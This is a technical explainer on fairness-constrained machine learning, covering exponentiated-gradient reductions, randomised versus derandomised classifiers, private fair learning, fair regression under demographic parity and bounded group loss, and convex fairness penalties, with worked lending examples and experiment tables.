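Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints, and the paper uses ρ ≤ 2. With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 16 × 400 × 1.61/0.0001, or about 103 million rounds, each with at least one training run. With little slack, ρ is close to 1, which cuts the bound to about a quarter. Going from 2 to 100 groups multiplies the bound by only 3.3. Greater precision increases it faster, since doubling B or halving ν quadruples it. If B and ν are scaled to the sampling error as the data grow, the bound grows as n² when α = 1/2.

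Actual runs are much shorter than this. Fairlearn stops after 50 iterations by default, and the AIF360 notebook mentioned earlier called the base learner 29 times. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extended Fairlearn's code in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*. On a laptop, training took about 10 seconds with one fairness criterion, compared with about 2 seconds for plain logistic regression.

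The bound is so much larger because it covers the worst case and assumes a tiny learning rate, about 0.00006 in this example. Fairlearn's shortcut for choosing the mixture's probabilities also reduces the number of rounds.

The algorithm measures the remaining gain in every round, and the bounds on error and violation depend only on that gain. A run that brings it below ν after 29 rounds therefore has the same guarantee as one that takes millions. If a run hits the iteration cap first, the guarantee holds only for the larger gain remaining at that point.

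### Why the answer is randomised

Suppose a bank requires equal approval rates in two groups and has two models. The first has an error of 0.15 and approves group a at a rate 0.10 higher than group b. The second has an error of 0.18 and a gap of −0.05, so it favours group b. Neither model qualifies. If the bank uses the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, it gets

gap = 1/3 × 0.10 − 2/3 × 0.05 = 0, and

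error = 1/3 × 0.15 + 2/3 × 0.18 = 0.17.

The two gaps cancel, and the mixture is more accurate than the second model.

A deterministic rule must give the same decision to everyone with the same recorded features, so when there are few distinct records it can produce only a few approval rates. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity approve everyone or no one. Both have an error of 1/2, while a randomised classifier satisfies the same criterion with an error of 3/8.

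### The objection to randomised decisions

In the bank's mixture, an applicant whom only the first model would approve has a one-in-three chance of approval. Two such applicants with identical records can therefore get opposite decisions. If the bank makes a new draw for each application, an applicant who applies three times has a 70% chance of being approved at least once.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) describes two problems with randomised classifiers. They can treat the same person differently on different occasions, which violates an intuitive idea of fairness. Someone can also get a wrong decision from a good classifier by trying repeatedly, since one that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred tries.

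Grid search avoids both problems, but it can be used only when there are few groups. In the 2018 experiments, it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results closely matched those of exponentiated gradient.

Derandomisation keeps the mixture's approval rates but fixes each person's decision. Write f(x) for the probability that the mixture approves an applicant with features x. The simplest method draws a single threshold r between 0 and 1 and approves everyone with f(x) ≥ r. The approval rates match the mixture's on average over possible draws, but the bank makes only one draw. In the example, f(x) can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If r falls between 1/3 and 2/3, the rule approves exactly the people whom the second model approves, and the gap is again −0.05.

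Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one. Their method, as Wu and colleagues describe it, varies the threshold between applicants, computing it from each applicant's features with a hash function, which turns an input into a scrambled but repeatable number. Identical applicants therefore get the same decision. If the applicants are spread over many hash values, the deviations largely average out and the overall rates stay close to those of the randomised classifier. According to a review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the paper appeared, the resulting classifiers performed close to the randomised one in experiments, and better than a single threshold.

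Hashing can treat nearly identical applicants differently because it gives them unrelated thresholds. If two applicants have approval probabilities of 0.60 and 0.62, a single threshold for everyone separates them only if it falls between those values, which has a probability of 2%. With independent thresholds, they get different decisions about 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as bad in this respect as tossing a separate coin for every person.

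They propose a compromise based on locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar inputs the same value. Suppose the mixture satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·d(x, x′) + β,

where d measures how different two applicants are, and α (unrelated to the exponent above) and β are constants. Their method raises α by at most 1/2 and β by a small ε, with the left side now being the probability of different decisions. It also keeps the overall approval rates close to the mixture's with high probability. Someone still has to choose d, and so decide which applicants count as similar.

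These methods give identical applicants the same decision, but they don't give the disputed applicants a better reason for it, since a hash of someone's features is as irrelevant to repayment as a coin toss. A bank that must justify each refusal by the applicant's own record has more reason to choose grid search and accept a worse trade-off.

### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on four data sets, using 75% of each for training and 25% for testing:

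| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 a year | gender, or gender combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race (black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | having a prestigious occupation | gender |

The base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The experiments covered demographic parity and equalized odds, with slack from 0.001 to 0.1. Disparity was the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate.

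The baselines were unconstrained training, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, and Kamiran and Calders' reweighting and relabelling methods. Relabelling changes the labels of training examples close to the decision boundary. The comparison used reweighting and relabelling only for demographic parity, and relabelling only when there were two groups.

Almost all the methods lowered disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch census data were the main exception, with the largest relative increase in error. The reduction matched or beat every baseline, up to statistical uncertainty. Post-processing made disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more error than the reduction had at the same disparity. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left substantial disparity, while relabelling frequently produced models that were worse than available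 alternatives in both accuracy and disparity.

To compare the other methods fairly with post-processing, the researchers gave every method the protected attribute as a feature. The experiments therefore did not test how well the reduction performs without that attribute.

The baselines also included no convex penalty or convex constraint. The paper mentions such methods, including the one by Donini and colleagues, but sets them aside because they work only with particular kinds of classifier and their guarantees typically need strong assumptions about the data. The experiments are therefore evidence that the reduction does well against pre-processing and post-processing, but they don't show whether it beats a convex method.

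### More classes and several criteria at once

The 2018 algorithm handles yes/no decisions. The generalised exponentiated gradient of Boubekraoui and colleagues handles any number of classes and can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. It requires equal prediction rates across groups for every class, so users don't have to specify a favourable outcome. With two groups and m classes, this takes 4m constraints for demographic parity and 4m² for equalized odds, or 20 and 100 for five classes.

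Each record now gets one weight per class, and the base learner trains with the class that has the largest positive weight as the record's label. After t rounds, the remaining gain is still a term proportional to 1/√t plus an allowance for a base learner that only comes close to the best classifier.

The researchers tested three versions, one for each criterion and one for both, on seven multi-class data sets with between 1,473 and 20,427 records. All three reduced the disparity of logistic regression on every data set, by up to 92%. Predictive quality held up except on the two data sets with the most classes. In 90.5% of comparisons, at least one version matched or beat plain logistic regression on both disparity and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), and beat it on one of them. That figure is based on the best of the three versions in each comparison, so a user who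 must choose one version in advance should expect a somewhat lower rate.

The new method also did better than a post-processing method for several classes. It did better than DEMV, a pre-processing method, when the base learner was gradient-boosted trees, but DEMV was the better choice with random forests.

On three data sets with two classes, enforcing both criteria reduced every measure of disparity. The original algorithm did better on whichever criterion it targeted, but on Adult, enforcing demographic parity alone made the gaps in error rates larger than in the unconstrained model. The combined version suits a user who cannot accept worsening one criterion to improve another.

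### Imbalanced data and large networks

The guarantee is weak for small groups, and in practice fairness can generalise poorly. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. The networks' accuracy generalised well, but the difference between training and test data was more than ten times larger for equalized odds than for error. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no disparity on that data, which leaves the fairness constraints little to correct.

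FIFA changes the loss inside the base learner. During training, it subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class, so the network has to get each example right with room to spare. For an example with label y from group a, the margin is

C/ñ_y^(1/4) + δ_(y,a).

C is a constant, and ñ_y is the number of examples with label y, reduced if one of the groups with that label is small. The rarer group within each label gets the extra margin δ_(y,a). This moves the decision boundary further from the groups with the fewest examples, where new cases are most likely to be misclassified. The model needs the protected attribute only during training.

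For CelebA, Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with grid search, because exponentiated gradient would have had to store every network in the mixture. For logistic regression on Adult and the Dutch census, they used exponentiated gradient. These are the disparities in equalized odds on test data:

| Data set | Slack | Reduction alone | Reduction with FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.01 | 20.29% | 2.75% |
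| CelebA | 0.05 | 17.92% | 3.29% |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 26.15% | 2.65% |
| Adult | 0.01 | 6.75% | 2.78% |
| Adult | 0.05 | 7.86% | 4.93% |
| Adult | 0.10 | 10.08% | 5.97% |
| Dutch census | 0.01 | 4.43% | 4.35% |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 4.43% | 4.43% |
| Dutch census | 0.10 | 4.41% | 4.35% |

The gains are large for the deep network, moderate on Adult and negligible on the Dutch data. An older margin method that ignores the protected attribute already achieved much of the improvement on CelebA, with disparities between 2.96% and 5.57%. The table also somewhat overstates FIFA's advantage, because it shows the settings that did best on the test data and FIFA had more settings to tune. But tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference on CelebA, which is large and persisted when the researchers repeated the training 20 times with the chosen settings.

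### Keeping the protected attribute private

A lender may need data on race to train a fair model but be barred from holding that data. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues consider a regulator that holds the data and trains the model on the lender's behalf. The finished model could still reveal individuals' race. For instance, a support vector machine consists of training records, so publishing one that uses race as a feature reveals the race of the people in those records.

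Their version of the reduction satisfies differential privacy with respect to the protected attribute. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's recorded group, then for any set O of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in O) ≤ e^ε·P(output from D′ is in O) + δ.

With small ε and δ, the model reveals very little about any one person's group beyond what general patterns in the data suggest. If zip code predicts race, the lender can still guess a person's race from their zip code.

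The algorithm adds randomness to both players' steps. It adds noise to the violations before the λ-player receives them, and the Q-player picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the classifier's loss rises. The noise must be larger when there are more rounds or when the smallest combination of group and label has fewer records. For example, suppose there are two groups, 50 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the smallest combination makes up 5% of the data. With 10,000 records, the formula gives a noise scale of 0.77, while the violations themselves can hardly exceed 1. Some of this noise averages out over the rounds. With a million records, the scale falls to 0.008.

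Privacy also changes the role of B. In the original algorithm, a larger B tightens the fairness constraints, and the only drawback is more computing time. In the private version, the bound on violation still contains 1/B, but the bound on extra error grows in proportion to B, and additional rounds can't remove that error because they require more noise. Jagielski and colleagues show that this trade-off nearly disappears if the model may use the protected attribute at prediction and has to equalise only false positive rates, conditions that the lender in their example could not meet.

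Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, later gave a private algorithm for a broader class of problems. It needs asymptotically less data than an earlier private method for approximate equalized odds, and exponentially less in some cases. The result is theoretical and concerns how data requirements scale, so a lender can't use it to predict how accurate a private fair model would be on a loan book of ordinary size.

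## Extending the reduction to real-valued predictions

In their 2019 paper on regression, Agarwal and colleagues adapted the reduction to models that output a score instead of a decision. The method covers demographic parity and bounded group loss. It requires labels and predictions between 0 and 1, and a loss that changes by no more than the combined change in the label and the prediction. Half the squared loss, (y − u)²/2 for a label y and a prediction u, meets this condition, as does logistic loss after rescaling.

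### A grid of cut-offs

Suppose the bank now predicts the share of a loan that each applicant will repay. Demographic parity limits the gap between each group's approval rate and the overall rate at every cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs between 0 and 1, and each would need its own multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues keep only the N cut-offs 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and round every score down to a multiple of 1/N. Moving a cut-off within the gap between neighbouring grid points then changes nobody's decision, so constraints that hold at the grid points also hold at every other cut-off. With two groups, there are four constraints at each cut-off, so 40 cut-offs give 160 constraints.

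This works only if the bank uses the rounded scores. If everyone in group a scores 0.51 and everyone in group b scores 0.52, no cut-off on a grid of 40 intervals separates them. But a loan officer who applied a cut-off of 0.515 to the unrounded scores would approve all of group b and none of group a. The problem seems to be less severe on real data. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, reran the method with a grid of 40 intervals and found that disparity on the grid approximated the exact disparity well.

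The grid also reduces accuracy somewhat. When measuring the loss, the method replaces each score with the midpoint of its interval and also rounds the labels. Each step changes a value by at most 1/(2N), so the measured loss is off by at most 1/N. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best fair predictor on the grid has a loss at most 1/N above that of the best fair predictor without a grid.

At N = 40 the bound is 0.025, which is weak because a model that misses every label by 0.2 has a halved squared loss of only 0.02. The loss typically changes by much less. If rounding errors are spread evenly and unrelated to the model's own errors, replacing scores by midpoints adds about 1/(24N²), or 0.00003, to the halved squared loss.

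For logistic regression, the grid is evenly spaced in log-odds rather than in probability. With 40 intervals between log-odds of −5 and 5, neighbouring cut-offs near the middle correspond to probabilities of 50% and 56%, while those at the top are 0.2 percentage points apart. A lender whose decisions depend on probabilities around 50% may want a finer grid in that range.

### Turning a regressor into a classifier

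The 2018 reduction works on classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore turn each regressor f into a classifier that takes the cut-off as an extra feature:

h_f(x, z) = 1 if f(x) ≥ z, and 0 otherwise.

The share of a group for which h_f outputs 1 at cut-off z is exactly the rate that the fairness constraint limits. The loss takes more work. Raising a score past the cut-off z moves it from the interval just below z to the one just above, so the cost of a "yes" at z is the resulting change in loss, multiplied by N:

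c(y, z) = N·[ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N))].

A "no" costs nothing. Averaging the costs over all N cut-offs gives the loss on the grid, minus the loss that the lowest possible score would have. For halved squared loss the formula simplifies:

c(y, z) = (N/2)·[(z − y + 1/(2N))² − (z − y − 1/(2N))²] = z − y.

Take a borrower who repaid half of a loan, so y = 0.5, and a grid with the cut-offs 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The costs of a "yes" are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A "yes" below the true value earns a reward and a "yes" above it incurs a charge, and both grow with the distance. (The last cost needs a correction. No score can exceed 1, so the paper caps the upper value in the formula at 1, which reduces the cost at the top cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.22.)

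| Score | Cut-offs reached | Average cost | Loss on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.063 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.25, 0.5 | −0.063 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 1.0 | all four | 0.055 | 0.125 |

The last two columns always differ by 0.070, so a learner that minimises the average cost also minimises the loss. Scores of 0.3 and 0.6 tie because the midpoints of their intervals, 0.375 and 0.625, are equally far from 0.5.

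The bank could instead train a separate fair classifier for every cut-off. But those classifiers might refuse an applicant at a cut-off of 0.5 and approve the same applicant at 0.7, which would be hard to explain. Thresholding a single score prevents this but sometimes reduces accuracy. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, analyse the case of two groups, squared loss and a model that may not use the protected attribute at prediction. If the most accurate fair classifiers never approve an applicant at one cut-off after refusing them at a lower one, thresholding the best fair score produces the best fair classifier at every cut-off. Otherwise, the thresholded score is suboptimal for at least one cut-off. Divol and Gaucher construct examples of both situations. When the model may use the protected attribute, one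 score is enough for all cut-offs.

### Adding the multipliers

The game between the two players runs as it does for classification, but with a signed multiplier λ_(a,z) for each group and cut-off. For a person in group a, the cost of a "yes" at z becomes

c(y, z) + N·(λ_(a,z)/p_a − Σ_g λ_(g,z)),

where p_a is again the group's share of the records. The term in brackets is the surcharge from the 2018 reduction. The factor N appears because the loss is an average over all the cut-offs, while each constraint concerns just one.

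Suppose that groups a and b make up 25% and 75% of the records, and that too few people in group a score 0.75 or more. The λ-player has reached λ_(a,0.75) = −0.03, with all other multipliers at zero. At that cut-off, the surcharge is 4 × (−0.12 + 0.03) = −0.36 in group a and 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 in group b. For borrowers who repaid half of their loans, the costs are now:

| Cut-off | Without fairness | Group a | Group b |
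|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

For the borrower in group a, who repaid only half, the score that minimizes the objective now lies between 0.75 and 1. In group b, any score from 0.25 up to 0.75 still minimizes it.

The earlier guarantees carry over with small changes. Going from 4 constraints to 160 roughly triples the bound on the number of rounds. The bound on the violation is (2 + 2ν)/B instead of (1 + 2ν)/B, because costs can now range from −1 to 1. If N grows in proportion to √n, the extra loss and disparity on new data typically shrink at the same rates as for classification. These guarantees assume that the base learner always finds the lowest-cost classifier of the form h_f.

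### Three base learners

The direct approach gives a cost-sensitive learner every record N times, once for each cut-off. With 40 cut-offs, 1,000 records become 40,000 examples. An ordinary classifier won't work, because the learner has to compare a single score f(x) with the cut-off. Divol and Gaucher object that such a learner may not be available in practice, but Agarwal and colleagues had already argued that gradient-based learners can usually be adapted. For their own experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained a linear model with hinge loss, a convex surrogate for the weighted classification error. This made each call to the learner a linear program, but it also meant that even the direct approach did not meet the assumption behind the guarantee.

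The second approach uses ordinary least squares and keeps the data set at n examples. For each record, it adds up the costs of all the cut-offs that a score would reach, finds the score with the lowest total and makes that score the record's new label U. The base learner then minimises

Σ_i (U_i − f(x_i))².

In the example, the borrower in group a gets the label 0.75, while the borrower in group b can keep 0.5. The new label depends only on the old label and the group, so it needs to be calculated only once for each combination of the two.

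This is a heuristic, because the squared distance from U can differ greatly from the costs that produced U. As λ_(a,0.75) falls from 0 to −0.02, the cost at 0.75 for the borrower in group a drops from 0.25 to 0.01, but the label stays at 0.5, so the least-squares fit is unaffected. Just below −0.0208, the label jumps to 0.75. The weights given to a cost-sensitive learner would change gradually throughout.

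The third approach uses the same new labels but trains with the loss the user cares about. It makes two weighted copies of each record, with labels and weights chosen so that their combined loss is lowest at U. For logistic loss, a record with U = 0.75 becomes one copy with label 1 and weight 0.75, and another with label 0 and weight 0.25. This works for any loss that is convex in the prediction, provided suitable labels exist.

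Agarwal and colleagues timed a single call to each learner on 1,000 Law School records:

| Base learner | Training examples | Linear model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive | n·N | 18.94 s | not run |
| Least squares | n | 3.48 s | 3.60 s |
| Matching loss (logistic) | 2n | 3.62 s | 3.69 s |

A complete run needs many calls, and more when the limit is tight. In experiments by Deza and colleagues, training a linear model on Communities and Crime, a data set of 1,994 communities, took 76 seconds with a slack of 0.50 and 407 seconds with a slack of 0.01. On the full Law School data, which is ten times as large, training took between 10 and 37 minutes.

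### Bounded group loss

Bounded group loss needs neither a grid nor new labels. The constraint limits the same loss that the objective minimises, so the Lagrangian is just a weighted sum of the losses on individual records. With a multiplier λ_a ≥ 0 for each group, a record in group a gets the weight

1 + λ_a/p_a.

If group a makes up 25% of the data and λ_a = 0.5, its records have a weight of 3, while records in a group well within its limit have a weight close to 1. Computing each best reply takes one call to any learner that accepts example weights.

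The guide to version 0.7.0 of Fairlearn lists bounded group loss as the library's only constraint for regression. The guide's example has two groups with average losses of 0.05 and 0.5 and a limit of 0.1. The second group exceeds the limit by 0.4, so its multiplier would rise from round to round, increasing the weight of its records. Users also supply a range of values, and Fairlearn clips predictions to that range to keep the loss bounded.

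A model can always satisfy demographic parity by giving everyone the same score, but bounded group loss may be impossible to achieve. The algorithm therefore returns no model if any group's training loss exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. With high probability, this happens only when no mixture of the candidate models meets the limits on the whole population. Because of the small tolerance, the algorithm may still return a model that slightly exceeds a limit when no mixture can meet them all. A user can find roughly the lowest worst-group loss that the data and features allow by lowering the limit ζ until the algorithm returns no model.

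With a convex loss such as squared error, a bank can also avoid random predictions by giving each applicant the average of the scores from the models in the mixture, weighted by the models' probabilities. By convexity, the loss of this average is no higher than the expected loss of the random draw for every group.

But averaging can break demographic parity. Suppose two models each give half of every group a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. In group a, both models give each person the same score, while in group b, everyone who gets a 1 from one model gets a 0 from the other. Both models satisfy demographic parity, and so does a random choice between them. Averaging, however, gives everyone in group b a score of 0.5 and leaves group a split between 0 and 1, so the KS disparity is 0.5.

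### The 2019 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested only the demographic parity method, so the paper offers no experimental evidence on bounded group loss. They used three data sets:

| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Loss | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | probability of an income above $50,000 | logistic | gender |
| Law School | 20,649 | grade point average | squared | race (white or non-white) |
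| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | violent crimes per 100,000 people | squared | whether most residents are white |

They also drew random subsamples of 2,000 records from Adult and Law School, making five data sets. They used half of each for training and half for testing. The grid had 40 cut-offs, and the models were either linear or boosted-tree ensembles. They ran the cost-sensitive learner only on the three small data sets because it was so slow. They reported results for trees only on the two large ones because trees badly overfitted the small ones.

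Agarwal and colleagues trained each learner with a range of slacks, kept the models on the accuracy–fairness frontier of the training data, and measured those on the test data. All versions of the reduction lowered disparity substantially, in most cases with little increase in loss. The exception was Communities and Crime, where reducing disparity increased the loss more. They suggest treating a steep trade-off like this as a reason to examine the quality of each group's data. The right response may be to get better data or add new features, or in some settings not to use a model at all.

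On the squared-loss tasks, the reduction beat a baseline by Johnson and colleagues. The baseline was the linear model with the lowest squared error among those whose predictions are uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Zero correlation equalises only the groups' average scores, so the KS disparity can still be large. The baseline also had no setting to adjust, so it gave a single model rather than a frontier.

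On the logistic tasks, the researchers also ran the 2018 classification reduction with logistic regression or boosted trees as the base learner, and evaluated its models' scores instead of their yes/no decisions. It did slightly better than the new method, although the difference was statistically significant only on the full Adult data. This is surprising because the classification reduction enforces parity at a single threshold, while the experiment measured disparity at all thresholds.

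Agarwal and colleagues blame the least-squares and matching-loss heuristics, and leave better ones to future work. The results on Adult partly fit this explanation, since the matching-loss heuristic did better there than least squares. On most data sets, though, both heuristics did about as well as the much slower cost-sensitive learner. For a logistic task, it makes sense to try the classification reduction too and check its disparity at every threshold, since its training limits disparity at only one.

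The baselines included no convex fairness penalty. Later work added that comparison, in one case with random forests. Deza and colleagues also examined the randomised predictors that the 2019 method produced. They found that the predictors mixed high-probability models that were accurate but less fair with low-probability models that were fair but inaccurate. The mixture meets the fairness limit on average, but a few applicants will by chance get their score from an inaccurate model.

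### Doing without the grid, or constraining less of it

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) explain in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* that choosing N involves a trade-off, because a finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds constraints. They kept the grid but used it in post-processing. Their method adjusts an existing regression model's predictions using unlabelled records and a second model that estimates each person's group from the other features. At prediction time, it uses this estimate instead of the protected attribute itself.

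Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, consider the grid a key limitation of the 2019 method because it introduces approximation error and another setting to tune. Their alternative fits a predictor for each group, converts each prediction into a rank within the person's own group, and maps equal ranks to equal scores. With squared loss, the common score is the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. If the 80th percentile is 0.6 in a group with 25% of the population and 0.8 in a group with 75%, everyone at the 80th percentile of their group gets 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. The approach also covers losses for which no such formula exists. But it needs each applicant's group at prediction time, so a lender barred from using race in its decisions cannot replace the reduction with it.

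Other researchers question whether parity should hold at every cut-off. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that constraining the whole distribution can distort predictions in ranges where fairness is not a concern. Lending audits, for example, commonly compare approval rates at the cut-offs that lenders actually use. Their post-processing method fixes the share of each group that falls below a few chosen scores, and it too needs the protected attribute at prediction time. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, constrain only the tails of the distribution.

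The 2019 reduction could be relaxed in much the same way. A bank could keep all 40 cut-offs for measuring the loss but attach multipliers only to the two or three it expects to use. It would lose the guarantee that any cut-off it chose later would also be fair, so the relaxation makes sense only if the bank can commit to its cut-offs before training.

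## Convex fairness penalties for regression

Instead of calling a learner repeatedly, a convex method can add a fairness penalty to the training objective. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, proposed a family of such penalties for linear and logistic regression. Their objective for a vector of weights w is

ℓ(w) + λ·f(w) + γ·‖w‖₂.

The loss ℓ is the mean squared error for linear regression and the log loss for logistic regression. The parameter λ sets the strength of the fairness penalty f. The last term, a variant of the ridge penalty, limits overfitting by keeping the model's weights small.

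### Three penalties on pairs of people

All three versions of f compare people across groups. Person i is in group 1, which has n₁ members, and person j is in group 2, which has n₂. Their scores differ by g_ij = w·x_i − w·x_j. Each pair has a weight d(y_i, y_j), which is largest when the two people had the same outcome.

- Individual penalty: (1/n₁n₂)·Σ d(y_i, y_j)·g_ij²
- Group penalty: [(1/n₁n₂)·Σ d(y_i, y_j)·g_ij]²
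- Hybrid penalty, for yes/no outcomes: [average g_ij over pairs with two positive outcomes]² + [average g_ij over pairs with two negative outcomes]²

For yes/no outcomes, Berk and colleagues set a pair's weight d to 1 if the outcomes match and to 0 otherwise. For real-valued outcomes, they standardise y and use d = exp(−(y_i − y_j)²). The weight is 1 for a pair with equal outcomes, 0.37 for a pair one standard deviation apart, and 0.02 for a pair two standard deviations apart.

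The penalties differ in which gaps can cancel. In the individual penalty, squaring comes before adding, so nothing cancels. In the group penalty, a gap in favour of group 1 can offset any gap in favour of group 2. The hybrid penalty allows this only among people with the same outcome. Two small examples show the difference:

| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Individual | Group | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
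| 0.8 and 0.4, both repaid | 0.6 and 0.6, both repaid | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 repaid, 0.3 defaulted | 0.6 repaid, 0.5 defaulted | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the model favours group 1 among good borrowers and group 2 among defaulters, but the group penalty is still zero.

The cancellation can also be lopsided. With yes/no outcomes, the group penalty equals

[b₁b₂·G⁺ + (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)·G⁻]²,

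where b₁ and b₂ are the shares who repaid, and G⁺ and G⁻ are the gaps in average score among good borrowers and among defaulters. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repaid, the two gaps have weights of 0.48 and 0.08. A gap of 0.1 among good borrowers then takes an opposite gap of 0.6 among defaulters to cancel it.

In logistic regression, w·x is the log-odds of a positive outcome, so the penalties compare log-odds rather than probabilities. The penalty is the same for predictions of 50% and 73% as for predictions of 98.2% and 99.3%, because both pairs differ by 1 in log-odds.

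### What the penalties do to a linear model

Each gap equals w·(x_i − x_j), which is linear in w. Its square is therefore convex, and so is a sum of these squares with non-negative weights. The pair weights stay fixed during training because they depend only on the recorded outcomes. Both losses and the norm are also convex, so a standard solver can find the best w without a randomised predictor.

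The group penalty simplifies to (w·δ)², where

δ = (1/n₁n₂)·Σ d(y_i, y_j)·(x_i − x_j)

is a weighted mean difference in features between the groups. It grows only with the part of w that points along δ. The individual penalty is a full quadratic form, wᵀDw, with

D = (1/n₁n₂)·Σ d(y_i, y_j)·(x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ.

It grows with every weight on a feature that differs between people in similar pairs, even if the groups have the same average.

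Consider a model with two weights, the loss (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² and δ = (1, 0), and leave out the ridge term. The group penalty is w₁², and the minimum lies at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 1. The gap w·δ is therefore 1/(1 + λ), and the loss rises by (λ/(1 + λ))²:

| λ | Gap | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

Halving the gap raises the loss by 0.25, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the loss by another 0.56. The second weight stays the same throughout. If the features were correlated, the other weights would also change to partly compensate for the change in the first, but under squared loss w would still move along a single straight line as λ grows.

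If the loss is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, a penalty can move the weights by at most λ/μ times its slope at the new solution. In the example, μ is 2 and the slope is 2/(1 + λ), so the limit is λ/(1 + λ), which is exactly how far w₁ moved. The slope depends on the fitted model, so the bound can be computed only after training. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses the factor λ/μ to bound the effect of a fairness penalty on two measures of credit risk.

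As λ grows, the group penalty need not turn the model into a constant. Berk and colleagues infer that it does because a constant model minimises all of their penalties. However, every w with w·δ = 0 has a group penalty of zero, and minimising the loss selects the most accurate of them. In the example, w approaches (0, 1), so the predictions still vary with the second feature. Their inference fits the individual penalty better. If D is the identity matrix, both weights equal 1/(1 + λ), so the model approaches a constant as λ grows.

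In Berk and colleagues' experiments, though, the models converged to the best constant on every data set. The ridge term is a likely reason. For each λ, they chose the ridge coefficient γ that minimised loss plus λ times the fairness penalty on held-out data, and the chosen γ rose with λ. Because δ varies from sample to sample, a gap that is zero in training reappears on held-out data. If the held-out δ is (1, 0.1), the model (0, 1) has a penalty of 0.01, which at λ = 1,000 adds 10 to its loss of 1. The constant model (0, 0) has a loss of 2 and no penalty, so cross-validation would favour a γ large enough to shrink every weight.

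### Similar outcomes or equal averages

The three penalties measure how differently a model scores people from different groups who had similar outcomes, not how far it departs from demographic parity. With yes/no outcomes, all three are zero for a model that predicts every outcome correctly, even when the groups repay at different rates and the model therefore violates demographic parity. The penalties are thus closer to equalized odds, and like equalized odds they treat the recorded outcomes as correct.

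With real-valued outcomes, the link to accuracy is looser because pairs with somewhat different outcomes still count. If outcomes in both groups follow the same normal distribution, a perfect model has a group penalty of zero but an individual penalty of about 0.18.

With a constant pair weight, the group penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. Driving it to zero makes those averages equal, which is a much weaker condition than demographic parity. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei and Li, 2023) enforces equal means in kernel regression, which can fit curved relationships. The method restricts the search to functions that satisfy the condition, which gives a closed-form solution. The paper also offers a relaxed version that trades fairness against accuracy.

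Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, penalise unequal means for any number of groups. Their penalty is

(λ/2)·Σ_g π_g²·Δ_g²,

where π_g is a group's share of the population and Δ_g is the difference between its average score and the overall average. For linear regression this too has a closed-form solution. But the shares make the penalty weak for small minorities. With two groups, the sum equals 2(π₁π₂)² times the squared gap between them, which is 0.125 times the squared gap for equal groups and 0.0045 times for a minority of 5%. The same penalty on the same gap would need a λ about 28 times as large.

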